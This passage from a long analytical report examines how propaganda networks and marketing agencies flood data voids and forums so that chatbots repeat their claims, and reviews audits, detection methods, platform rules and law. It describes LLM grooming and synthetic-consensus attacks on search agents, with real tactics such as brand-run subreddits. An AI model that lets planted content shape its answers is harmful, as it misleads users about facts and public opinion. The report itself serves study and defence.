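The 34 links to Pravda are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. They came from only five questions, and Copilot produced 28 of them. On three questions, Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times, so those 24 answers are closer to three observations than to 24. Five of the ten narrower questions produced no Pravda links from any chatbot, so a question's obscurity alone isn't enough to make chatbots link to Pravda.

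A successful flood could also produce this pattern. A Pravda page has to outrank Reuters and the BBC on a well-covered subject, but it may have no competition on an obscure one. The flood and the data void are compatible explanations, because the network publishes the page and the chatbot cites it for lack of other sources.

The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids deliberately, but argue that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it, whereas a network looking for voids would concentrate on niche stories. This is a reasonable argument about intent, but a network that republishes nearly everything will fill many voids without aiming at them, and chatbot users will get the same false answers either way.

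The links also can't settle whether the network has influenced models through training, which is what the researchers mean by grooming. A link shows only what a chatbot retrieved. Pravda pages are in Common Crawl, and a model that had learned a claim from them could repeat it without citing a source. The low rate of false answers is better evidence against such influence than the pattern of links.

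Alyukov and colleagues also argue that ordinary users will rarely see these claims, because a chatbot repeats them only when the question is very specific, the topic is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. NewsGuard's best answer is that its questions reflect how people use chatbots. Someone who asks whether Zelensky bought a retreat that Hitler used has probably just seen that story on social media. That person's question meets the first two conditions, so the average over all questions understates their risk of being given a false answer.

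In *Taming the Machines*, Andreyeva argues that the two audits don't contradict each other, since false stories do best before they attract attention and rebuttals. She asked four chatbots about a new Pravda story, which claimed that Ukrainian investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre in the home of a friend of Zelensky. Perplexity confirmed it, ChatGPT hedged, and Grok and Gemini expressed doubt. A week later, Perplexity called the story an unverified rumour. We would expect this change if rebuttals had started to appear, but one question to four chatbots proves little.

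A void can also exist for a chatbot even when people can find good reporting. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study of state media in chatbots' citations, notes that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free. Paying for more journalism would not fill that kind of void unless chatbots could read it.

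About 18% of the 300 answers in ISD's audit cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Most came from better-known outlets such as RT. ChatGPT cited one RT article, reposted by an Azerbaijani website, in three languages. ISD counted citations whether or not the answer endorsed them, so the 18% is not a rate of false answers. Reporters Without Borders found in 2026 that most chatbots give users access to Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). That finding concerns compliance with sanctions more than the effect of flooding.

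### The audits of 2026

Audits of newer models differ just as widely in their results. Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe the largest, a study they published in December, in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, put them to five models, and scored nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

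No model did best on every measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. Some models cited Pravda sites, though far less often than reliable news sources.

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. A small sample can make a rate too high or too low, but it doesn't consistently raise it. How the audits chose and scored their questions better explains the overstatement, and a larger sample doesn't fix that by itself. The main advantage of Greene and Shapiro's study is that it used many questions and scored endorsement, missing context and citations separately.

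GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports rates about seven times as high. The October study tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71%.

Those figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude quoted the Russian defence ministry's claim to have captured it. Claude then explained that every report it found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. The answer still counted as a repetition, even though Claude had traced the reports to a single source, as a careful reader should.

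A more useful measure is how often the models presented a claim as true when they repeated it. Claude did so 28% of the time and Mistral 48%, or in about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question were also inconsistent, ranging from finding no evidence of a Russian takeover to reporting one as settled fact.

The same study came closest to testing whether particular sites cause false answers. The researchers blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the block. Blocking reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 to one. Yet a similar number of answers agreed with the claim, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking, but the result fits NewsGuard's warning that blocking Pravda would leave the original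 sources in place.

Two other audits fall between these extremes. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. The failure rate is 17%, or 48% if answers that omitted the origin count as failures. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard of recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked most of them, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

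NewsGuard's regular audits cover false news from any source, so they don't measure the Pravda network's influence. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a false information rate of 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported just over 28% in January 2026. The January audit used only ten claims, so a change in the rate may reflect harder or easier claims.

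A made-up example shows how a very high rate and a low one can both be correct. Suppose 2% of users' questions fall into data voids, where a chatbot repeats false claims 70% of the time, and the rate for all other questions is 5%. The overall rate is

$$0.02 \times 70\% + 0.98 \times 5\% = 6.3\%$$

An auditor who asks only about voids will report 70%, and one who samples ordinary questions will report about 6%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real share of void questions, because the companies hold the records of what people ask. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that the companies publish summaries of these records.

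### New brands start in a data void

A political claim usually falls into a data void only if journalists have missed it or not yet covered it. A new brand such as Ostrelle starts in one, unlike an established brand such as Colgate.

As with Apollo-9, an audit's result would depend on whether the questions named the product. If auditors asked about Ostrelle only by name, the campaign would look almost completely effective, but they might find no effect if they asked only what to put on a rash. Shoppers ask both kinds of question, often in sequence, since someone who sees a brand recommended may then ask about it by name.

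Commercial voids may last longer than political ones. The story about the Louvre jewels concerned a president's friend and a famous theft, so people had reasons to check it. Few journalists will investigate an unknown skin spray unless it injures someone. Customers may eventually fill the void with independent reviews, but a product that sells poorly will get few reviews.

Auditing product claims is also harder. NewsGuard could score an answer about Truth Social because whether Zelensky banned it is a matter of fact, but "best for sensitive skin" is an opinion that no fact-checker can refute. Counting how often chatbots name a brand doesn't solve the problem, because they might have named many of the promoted brands in Tang and colleagues' study without the promotion. An auditor could instead check whether an answer presents the praise as common opinion and what evidence it gives for that.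 To score the answer, the auditor would also need to know what customers really think.

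## Measuring public opinion when accounts and answers are both in doubt

Someone who wants to know what customers think of Ostrelle could count their posts, survey them or ask a chatbot. Counting posts is the cheapest method and the one a keyword saturation attack distorts most directly.

### Posts are not people

Suppose 1,000 genuine posts discuss the spray and 300 of them favour it. If an agency adds 400 favourable posts, the visible share becomes

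$$\frac{300+400}{1000+400} = 50\%$$

Opinion now looks evenly split, although 70% of the genuine posts are unfavourable.

Deleting the planted posts would bring the figure back to 30%, but that is a share of posts, and most customers never post. Suppose Ostrelle has 10,000 customers and 6,000 of them like it. If 5% of the satisfied customers post and 17.5% of the dissatisfied ones do, perhaps because people who get a rash have more to write about, there will be 300 favourable posts and 700 unfavourable ones. In that case, the fake posts happen to move the visible share closer to the true figure of 60%, so detecting and removing all of them would make the estimate less accurate.

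An analyst can't distinguish this case from one in which only 30% of customers like the spray by looking at the posts alone. The analyst would also have to know how likely each kind of customer is to post, which requires asking customers who didn't post.

Many companies nevertheless pay for software that measures how often and how favourably people mention their brand online. If Ostrelle's maker uses such a score to judge its agency, the agency can raise the score by 20 points just by writing the 400 posts, even if the public's opinion of Ostrelle hasn't changed.

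### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

Filtering out the fake accounts first is harder than a detector's accuracy suggests. Imagine a forum where 5% of accounts are coordinated, and a detector that catches 92% of those but also flags 8% of genuine accounts. Of 1,000 accounts, it flags 46 of the 50 coordinated ones and 76 of the 950 genuine ones. The chance that a flagged account is coordinated is therefore

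$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.92}{0.05 \times 0.92 + 0.95 \times 0.08} = \frac{0.046}{0.122} \approx 38\%$$

Banning every flagged account would remove more real people than fake ones, and reporting that 12% of the forum's accounts were fake would overstate the true share more than twofold.

The analyst can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong, by subtracting the false-alarm rate and rescaling:

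$$\frac{0.122 - 0.08}{0.92 - 0.08} = 5\%$$

But this estimate depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. The same formula would give 7.2% if the analyst assumed a rate of 6%, and 2.7% if the analyst assumed 10%. Developers usually estimate these rates on campaigns already caught, which may be the clumsiest ones.

The same detector does much better in a discussion that a campaign has flooded. Among the 1,400 posts about Ostrelle, each from a different account, it would flag 368 planted posts and 80 genuine ones, so 82% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged fans and critics at the same rate, 32% of the remaining posts would be favourable, close to the genuine 30%. But if the detector looked for the slogan, all 80 false alarms might be posts by people who liked the spray, and the favourable share would fall to 26%.

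The wording of a review may not reveal whether it is fake. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders': Fake Product Reviews are Indistinguishable to Humans and Machines* (2025) studied reviews written by language models. If a detector flags fake and genuine posts equally often, it is no better than picking accounts at random, so only 5% of its flags on the forum above would be right.

### Coordinated, automated and paid

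Coordination, automation and payment are separate properties, although people often use "bot" for any account they suspect of promotion. An account that posts the weather every hour is automated but not coordinated with other accounts. Fans who agree to praise a band's album on its release day are coordinated, but they are unpaid and type their own posts. A dermatologist who takes $500 for one favorable review of Ostrelle is paid, but uses no software and may not know about the agency's other accounts.

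Coordination, automation and payment also each require different evidence. Shared wording and timing can reveal coordination, and activity too regular for a human can reveal automation. Evidence of payment is in contracts and bank records, which outsiders rarely see. Because the evidence differs, the UCLA team could show that promotional accounts in China were coordinated but not whether software ran them.

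It is easy to mistake a person who posts machine-written text for an automated account. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) began by searching for tweets that accidentally revealed that a language model had written them, and found 12,226 from 9,112 accounts. The researchers checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to humans posting or sharing text ChatGPT had written.

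The researchers identified the actual botnet by its behaviour. They found 1,140 accounts that kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and named the network fox8 after one of the sites. Its operator had carelessly let the chatbot's slips through and promoted very few sites, so the number of accounts found does not show how many better-run networks existed at the time.

In a 2026 *Science* article on "AI swarms", Schroeder and colleagues expect later networks to be much harder to catch. Their account is mostly a forecast, and they describe malicious swarms as "imminent". They predict that one operator will run thousands of AI personas that coordinate in real time, vary their slang and posting rhythms, test millions of messages and create the illusion of majority agreement within days. Such a swarm would defeat most detectors because they mainly look for suspicious similarity. If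 the detection rate on the imaginary forum fell from 92% to 30% and false alarms stayed the same, only 16% of flagged accounts would be coordinated.

The article's evidence about the past is less alarming. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to reliance on human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, all of which language models can overcome. They also cite laboratory studies in which models changed deeply held beliefs. But even with better writing, a swarm would still have to reach the other 99% of users.

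### Half a billion posts, and who reacted to them

A very large network can have very little contact with anyone outside it. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly two years of posts that X's software had classified as Japanese and identified about 1.07 million accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese. It treated a wording as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times, and an account as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts.

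By that definition, 734,173 of the accounts were coordinated. X had suspended 97% of them by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. This supports the classification, although X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending an account.

The coordinated accounts wrote about 495 million posts but used only 545,291 distinct wordings, or about one for every 900 posts. A search for exact copies would have missed much of the repetition. After the researchers removed emoji, links, user names and similar clutter, the most common wording accounted for 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before the cleanup.

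Very little of this looks like an attempt to change opinions. About 30% of the posts had no recoverable message, 23% offered ways to make money, and less than 0.04% made political claims. One surge in November 2024 came days after X began paying users based on the engagement they attracted. The accounts may have been replying to each other for the money, though the researchers could not confirm this or rule out a fault in the data.

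The archive recorded reactions only for posts that drew at least 1,000 of them. The coordinated accounts had 116,532 such posts, which drew 486 million reactions, mostly from coordinated accounts. Posts with explicit sexual or illicit-trade vocabulary were the exception, with around 40% of their reactions coming from accounts not classified as Chinese-language. This figure is an upper limit on ordinary people's interest, because it includes reactions from Chinese-language accounts that posted too rarely to be classified.

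A brand manager who treated reactions as a sign of public interest would mostly have been counting the network's reactions to its own posts. Post counts would have been misleading too. The coordinated accounts went from 85,000 posts on 24 May 2025 to 953,000 the next day, and their share of all posts rose from 5.6% in April to 22.8% in June. Posting by accounts outside the Chinese-language group changed by no more than 20% over the same period. The share of the network's posts containing the word "opportunity" rose from almost zero in March to 38% in June, so a company with that word in its name might have mistaken the increase for public interest in the company.

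The study covers crude copying by one group of accounts in one part of X. It would miss a campaign that reworded each post, and it can't measure how many people read posts without reacting. Ichikawa and colleagues didn't study language models, which can retrieve a post or train on it even if no human has ever liked it. These posts may not have lasted long enough for that, because the median account was active for less than two days and X suspended nearly all of the accounts.

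### Asking the same question again

A different problem with asking a chatbot what people think is that its answer may change a minute later. The marketing-research company SparkToro collected 2,961 answers and found less than a one-in-100 chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would list the same brands twice, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. This test is very strict, though, because two lists of ten brands count as different if they disagree about one.

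Other researchers measure overlap by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five brands with three in common would score 3 out of 7, or 0.43. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent each of 200 questions to three chatbots 50 times from each of two countries, for a total of 60,000 answers. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeated German-language questions up to ten times from Switzerland. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 shopping questions that real people had typed into chatbots and asked each one three times.

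| Study | What the researchers compared | Overlap between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Items in lists about health, science, products and other topics | 0.57 (Perplexity) to 0.63 (ChatGPT) |
| Schulte and colleagues | Brands of sports goods, telecoms and electronics | 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the product type |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Individual products | 0.18 (ChatGPT), 0.29 (Gemini), 0.42 (Google's AI Overviews) |

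The scores in the last row are low partly because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, whereas Busch-Geertsema and colleagues merged different names for the same thing. But subjective questions also got less stable answers than objective ones in the larger study, and "which spray is best for sensitive skin?" is very subjective.

A chatbot's description of a product also changes from one answer to the next. For 27% to 40% of the shopping questions, depending on the system, one or two of the three answers called some product "the best" and the rest didn't. An auditor who asked once and read that Ostrelle was the best spray could easily have missed a more cautious answer.

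### How many runs are enough

The number of runs an auditor needs depends on the question. Eight runs almost always identify the brand a chatbot most often names first if that brand leads the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, as it did in seven in ten of the combinations that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested. If the gap is 10 points or less, eight runs identify the leader about half the time, and 25 runs only 60% of the time. Reporting how often each brand came first is then more honest than naming a winner.

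Measuring how often a brand appears takes more runs. If the true rate is $p$ and an auditor collects $n$ independent answers, the margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a brand that appears in half of a model's answers, the 95% margin of error is 35 percentage points with eight answers, 20 points with 25 and 10 points with 100. If a campaign raised a brand's rate from 10% to 30%, an auditor would need about 60 answers from before the campaign and 60 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

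Schulte and colleagues recommend far fewer runs, at least seven for brands and eight for sources. These minimums are probably too low. Their reported margin of error for brands falls 23% between seven runs and eight, from 15.8 points to 12.1, but one extra independent answer should reduce it by only about 6%. A 23% fall is what one would expect if the seven or eight answers were drawn without replacement from a pool of ten. The error then has to reach zero at ten, even though ten answers can't establish a chatbot's true rate.

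A small pilot is a better guide than a fixed number. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes this rule for comparing questions:

$$n = 4 \times \frac{\text{variance between runs}}{\text{variance between questions}}$$

Four runs of each question are enough if answers to one question vary as much as answers to different questions do, but 20 are needed if they vary five times as much. Across 250 very different questions, one or two runs gave reliable comparisons of how many brands the answers named. For five versions of one question about gifts, the data were too uncertain to determine how many runs were needed. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data. His company sells a product that uses the method.

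Asking a chatbot one question 100 times shows only how it answers that question. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in stability, while the topic, chatbot and country together accounted for less than 5%. Switching chatbots can still change the answer to an individual question. For 14 of the 200 questions, one chatbot almost always gave as its first item one that another never mentioned.

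The auditor also has to use the same service as the shopper. Many researchers send their questions through an API, which companies provide for software developers. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to the public website and the API a fraction of a second apart, the two shared only 12% of their source websites for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. The two may have run different models, but a shopper would have seen only the website's answer.

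When two websites have similar shares of citations, it can take many runs to tell which is cited more often. In an example from *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), one site received 9.5% of the citations across 200 queries about running gear and another received 6%. The ranges of plausible values overlapped, at 5.5% to 12.5% and 4% to 8%, so a brand manager who moved money from one site to the other might have been responding to chance.

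### How well models know what people think

These runs only show what a chatbot tends to answer. It could be consistently wrong about public opinion even if nobody had planted anything.

Language models made large errors in estimating public opinion during the 2024 US presidential election. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared nine model set-ups with five polls. Every set-up overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median estimate was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points too high, and two GPT-4 models put it above 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and less consistent. Giving models access to the internet didn't reliably help, although the polls were available online.

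Newer models do better, but a small survey would usually beat them. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. If $\theta_k$ is the true share of people who choose answer $k$, one person's answer has variance

$$V = \sum_k \theta_k(1-\theta_k)$$

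and a random sample of $r$ people has an expected squared error of $V/r$. A model with an average squared error of $G$ is therefore worth $r = V/G$ people.

On 961 questions from established surveys, 16 models each estimated public opinion about as accurately as a random sample of between 6 and 23 people. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate. If a product's true approval were 60%, a random sample of 23 customers would typically miss it by about 10 points. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49 people, but these polls came mainly from the United States and western Europe, where every model was more accurate. On surveys that covered Africa, Latin America and other populations less present online, even the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 people.

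Asking several chatbots is hardly better than asking one. All 16 models together were as informative as asking 25 people, barely more informative than the best model alone, because they mostly made the same mistakes. When the best model's estimate was off by more than five points, the second best's was off in the same direction 93% of the time. If four chatbots agree that everyone loves Ostrelle, they may have learned it from the same posts.

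Recent survey data are much more useful than the models. For questions that a US pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as answers from 286 people, compared with 18 to 86 for the models. Bang and colleagues ran the models without web search, so the study covers what the models learned in training. It doesn't test how they would answer after reading 400 planted posts.

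*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports more favourable results. On new survey questions, only 3% to 4% of the responses predicted by Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 would have had to change to match the real distribution of answers, or about 6% for particular groups. However, when a group differed from the country as a whole, the models gave it exactly the national figure in 14% to 20% of cases.

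Older models also exaggerated agreement. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), models playing American voters consistently overestimated how common a group's main opinion was. The way models were questioned caused part of the problem. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o mini on 84 political questions. When it answered 20 times as a member of a group, its answers were much too uniform. When it estimated the percentages directly, its predictions were closer to the real survey in 77% of comparisons. A shopper who asks what people think usually gets a phrase such as "widely loved", which could describe 55% or 95%, rather than percentages or a simulated panel.

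Public opinion can mean what people think or what they believe others think, and the two can differ. Surveys cited in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that a large majority of people worldwide would give up part of their income for climate action, but that people believe only 43% would. Models in that study predicted this mistaken belief well when researchers asked for it, which doesn't show that they confuse it with people's actual views. But a model that learns from what people write about each other could repeat a common misperception as fact, and planted posts might change what people believe other customers think of a product long before they change anyone's own view of it.

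Nearly all these surveys are about politics and society. The closest consumer test is *Beyond Averages* (2026), in which models predicted which of three brands shoppers would choose under various promotions. The best models predicted brand choice well, and better than they predicted whether people would buy at all or how much. But the prompt described the promotions, so the models had to predict reactions to an offer rather than work out an obscure spray's reputation from strangers' forum posts.

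### The missing experiment

The central claim about keyword saturation attacks is that planted posts can make a chatbot misreport what people think. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers ask a chatbot what people think of a product, flood its sources with such posts, ask again, and compare both answers with a survey.

The closest study, by Chen and colleagues, gave search agents a "synthetic consensus" made up of an institution's brief, a forum thread and a news article. It measured whether the agent endorsed the product, even with hedges. An agent that wrote "reviews are mixed, but I'd try it" would therefore have counted as fooled despite reporting no false consensus, while one that wrote "everyone loves it, but I'd avoid it" would have counted as safe despite reporting one. Luo and Chen did count phrases such as "frequently recommended", but their brand didn't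 exist, so they had no survey to compare the counts with.

A better experiment would create a real public whose opinion the researchers knew:

1. Send several harmless everyday products, such as a moisturiser and a phone case, to 1,000 testers each under invented brand names. After a month, survey all the testers.
2. Invite the testers to discuss the products on a private forum, without requiring them to. Comparing the posts with the survey reveals who chose to speak.
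3. Give the forum to language models through a private search engine, along with ordinary web pages. Ask each model what people think of the product, what percentage of users like it, and whether it would recommend it, about 100 times per product.
4. Add coordinated favourable posts about half of the products, chosen at random, and ask again. For comparison, add the same number of favourable posts by further real testers about some of the others.

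The error in a model's answer would then split into three parts:

$$\text{reported} - \text{true} = (\text{reported} - \text{visible}) + (\text{visible} - \text{genuine}) + (\text{genuine} - \text{true})$$

Here "visible" is the favourable share of all posts, "genuine" is the share among the testers' own posts, and "true" is the share in the survey. With the figures from the start of this section, the visible share is 50%, the genuine share is 30% and the true share is 60%. If a model reported that 80% of users liked the product, its total error would be

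$$80 - 60 = (80-50) + (50-30) + (30-60) = 30 + 20 - 30 = 20$$

The planted posts added 20 points, the model's own exaggeration added 30, and the silence of satisfied customers subtracted 30. An auditor who compared only the answer and the survey would find a 20-point error and might blame the campaign for all of it.

The change between the two rounds of questions would be the most important result. If the reported share rose from 30% to 50% after the flood of fake posts, the model would be responding to the number of posts. If it stayed near 30% after the fake posts but rose after the same number of real ones, the model would be distinguishing coordinated posts from real ones. If it stayed the same in both cases, the model would be ignoring real customers as well as fake ones.

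The experiment would leave out some obstacles a real campaign faces, such as moderators and search rankings. It would also leave out the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which can't search a private forum. Testing the training route would mean training copies of a model on the forum with and without the planted posts, which is affordable for small models but probably not for the largest ones.

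## Detection, platform rules and law

Forums, search engines and regulators have to deal with suspect posts without knowing what customers really think, so most look for signs that someone is trying to manipulate an answer, such as a page's style, an account's behaviour or an undisclosed payment.

### Recognising an optimised page

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, trained a program to recognise web pages rewritten to appeal to chatbots. For each of 400 questions about health, finance, technology and travel, they found a page from before October 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. Language models made two new versions of each page, one with polished grammar and phrasing and one written afresh from a summary. The originals and the new versions made up the 1,200 unoptimised examples. To make the other 2,000 examples, the researchers applied eight kinds of optimisation, including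 adding statistics, quotations and claims of authority.

They measured success mainly with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged pages that really are optimised, with recall $R$, the share of optimised pages that the program flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, but a useless program that flagged every page in the test would still score 0.770. Because 602 of the 962 pages were optimised, its precision would be 62.6% and its recall 100%.

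Some detectors that did better than this seem to have recognised AI writing instead of optimisation. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, scored 0.876, but its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 81% of the AI-written pages that nobody had optimised, compared with 4% of the other unoptimised pages. It would probably have flagged an honest product page that a shop owner had a chatbot write.

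Chu and colleagues' solution was to train on pairs of pages. The program gives every page a score $z$, which is higher for pages that look optimised. The training penalises it in two ways, where $o$ is an original page, $g$ its optimised version and $p$ its polished version:

$$\max\big(0,\; 2-(z_g-z_o)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad |z_p-z_o|$$

The first penalty is zero only if optimisation raises the score by at least 2, and the second only if polishing leaves the score unchanged. For example, if the original scored 0.5, the optimised version 1.5 and the polished version 0.8, the penalties would be 1 and 0.3. Adding these penalties to the usual training raised the F1 of ModernBERT, a small language model, from 0.862 to 0.944. Judging by the published figures, it still wrongly flagged about 12% of the unoptimised AI-written pages, but fewer than 1% of the others.

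Even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't detect a keyword saturation attack. If Ostrelle's maker adds statistics and quotations to an honest page about its allergy tests, the program should flag the page, although it is accurate and the company published it openly. The agency's 300 posts might all escape, because a short post that recommends a spray looks nothing like an optimised article. The program also checks each page separately, so it can't detect that 299 other posts recommend the same spray. The shared titles and posting times that exposed the Chinese network are much better evidence of coordination. Chu and colleagues write that a flagged page isn't necessarily false or harmful, and that their system is not for automatic blocking.

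### What 8.9% means

The team then ran the detector on live pages that Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned for 1,000 real search engine queries. Of the 10,095 pages still readable in July 2026, the detector flagged 898, or 8.90%. The share was slightly higher for Gemini's pages than for Google's. Across all the pages, the flagged share rose from 7.02% of those last modified in 2024 to 12.80% for 2025 and 16.36% for 2026.

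Chu and colleagues call these figures estimates because nobody knows which of the live pages someone had really optimised, and the detector makes mistakes. The size of the error depends on how many of the pages AI wrote. Subtracting false alarms at the rates implied by the test gives very different answers:

| Share of unoptimised live pages written by AI | Corrected share of optimised pages |
|---|---|
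| None | 8.9% |
| One-third, as in the test | 5.1% |
| Half | 3.1% |

False alarms could also account for some of the rise since 2024, because AI-written pages have become more common. They probably can't explain all of it, since a false-alarm rate of 12% is below 16.36%, but that assumes the detector works as well on live pages as in the test. Only a fifth of the pages gave a usable modification date, and a page modified in 2026 may have been optimised earlier.

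Many of the flagged pages were probably not covert. The detector flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages but 11 of the 54 from Amazon, where shoppers expect sellers to promote their products.

The researchers also rated 69% of the links on flagged pages as hard to verify, mostly because they led to sites with little editorial control. They didn't rate the links on unflagged pages, so this doesn't show that optimised pages cite worse sources than ordinary ones.

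### Reddit's removals

Reddit can use evidence that a page detector lacks, such as how an account behaves when it signs up. It introduced verified profiles for brands in late 2025. In March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would label permitted automated accounts and check that some users are human. The checks don't require people to reveal their identity, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). In July, Reddit said it was using language models to find subtle patterns of coordinated behaviour.

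Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet*. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the site also prevents 23 million views of spam and cancels almost two million inauthentic votes a day. Cancelling votes should make it harder to promote a planted post by buying them.

Reddit also reported that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg describes this as a drop from the same quarter a year earlier, but Engadget describes it as a drop from the previous three months. A post can influence a chatbot even if hardly anyone on Reddit reads it, so users seeing less spam doesn't show that chatbots are retrieving less planted text.

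One marketer's account suggests that removal often comes too late. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands get cited by chatbots, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of its Reddit posts within a day. Reddit has since removed some of them, and Ahmed keeps publishing new ones. The number of posts online at any time is roughly the number published per day multiplied by the number of days each stays up. An agency that publishes ten a day and loses each after three days will always have about 30 online. Unless Reddit deletes posts faster, the chatbot will still have plenty to find, even if every post is eventually deleted.

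Ahmed also said that some clients were cited more after creating their own subreddits. A company that moderates its own subreddit has no reason to delete its own promotion, so this tactic avoids one of Reddit's main defences, the volunteer moderators who made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025.

Ordinary members may also find it harder to help with detection, because Reddit has let users hide their posting history since 2025. The skin-spray recommendation on r/SkincareAddiction looked suspicious because an account had praised the same company in several forums.

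### Google's rules, and the gap elsewhere

Until May 2026, Google defined spam as an attempt to deceive users or push content up its rankings. The new definition also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Search Engine Land). According to PPC Land (2026), Google made the change on 15 May, extending existing rules to AI answers instead of adding new ones.

Several of those rules apply to saturation attacks. Google prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, including spreading them across multiple sites to hide the scale of the operation. It also treats promotional forum posts and comments as spam. The penalty is a lower ranking or removal from the results. This may hurt the forum more than the agency, which can open new accounts elsewhere.

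Google's spam policy does not name "inauthentic mentions", although PPC Land reports that it does. The phrase comes from a separate guide for website owners, in which Google says that seeking such mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Google gives no figures to show that the tactic works badly. Fake recommendations could still break the general rule against manipulating AI answers, but Google would have to distinguish them from genuine ones. PPC Land expects enforcement to take time, because Google needed years to build reliable systems against bought links.

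Competition law also limits what Google can do. Google normally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, which helps explain why marketers want to publish on respected sites. Its site reputation policy is meant to stop third parties from exploiting this. But under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published in August after talks with the European Commission, Google may now rank the offending section separately in the European Economic Area but no longer applies a manual penalty there. A covert advertisement on a newspaper's website could therefore rank lower in London than in Paris. Forums fall outside the policy, although the rule against user-generated spam still covers them.

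OpenAI's usage policies of January 2024 prohibited customers from generating "false online engagement", such as comments and reviews. That rule applies to an agency that writes its posts with ChatGPT, but not to one that writes them by hand or with a downloaded model for ChatGPT to find. Microsoft's guidelines for Bing prohibit pages with hidden instructions for its language models, but a saturation attack doesn't need such instructions.

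### What the law covers

American, European and British consumer law already prohibits much of what Ostrelle's agency did, because the agency posed as 300 customers. Whether the posts were accurate makes little difference.

| | Main rule | Who can be liable | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024 | Businesses that write or sell fake reviews, or buy reviews that they knew or should have known were fake | About $53,000 per violation (2025) |
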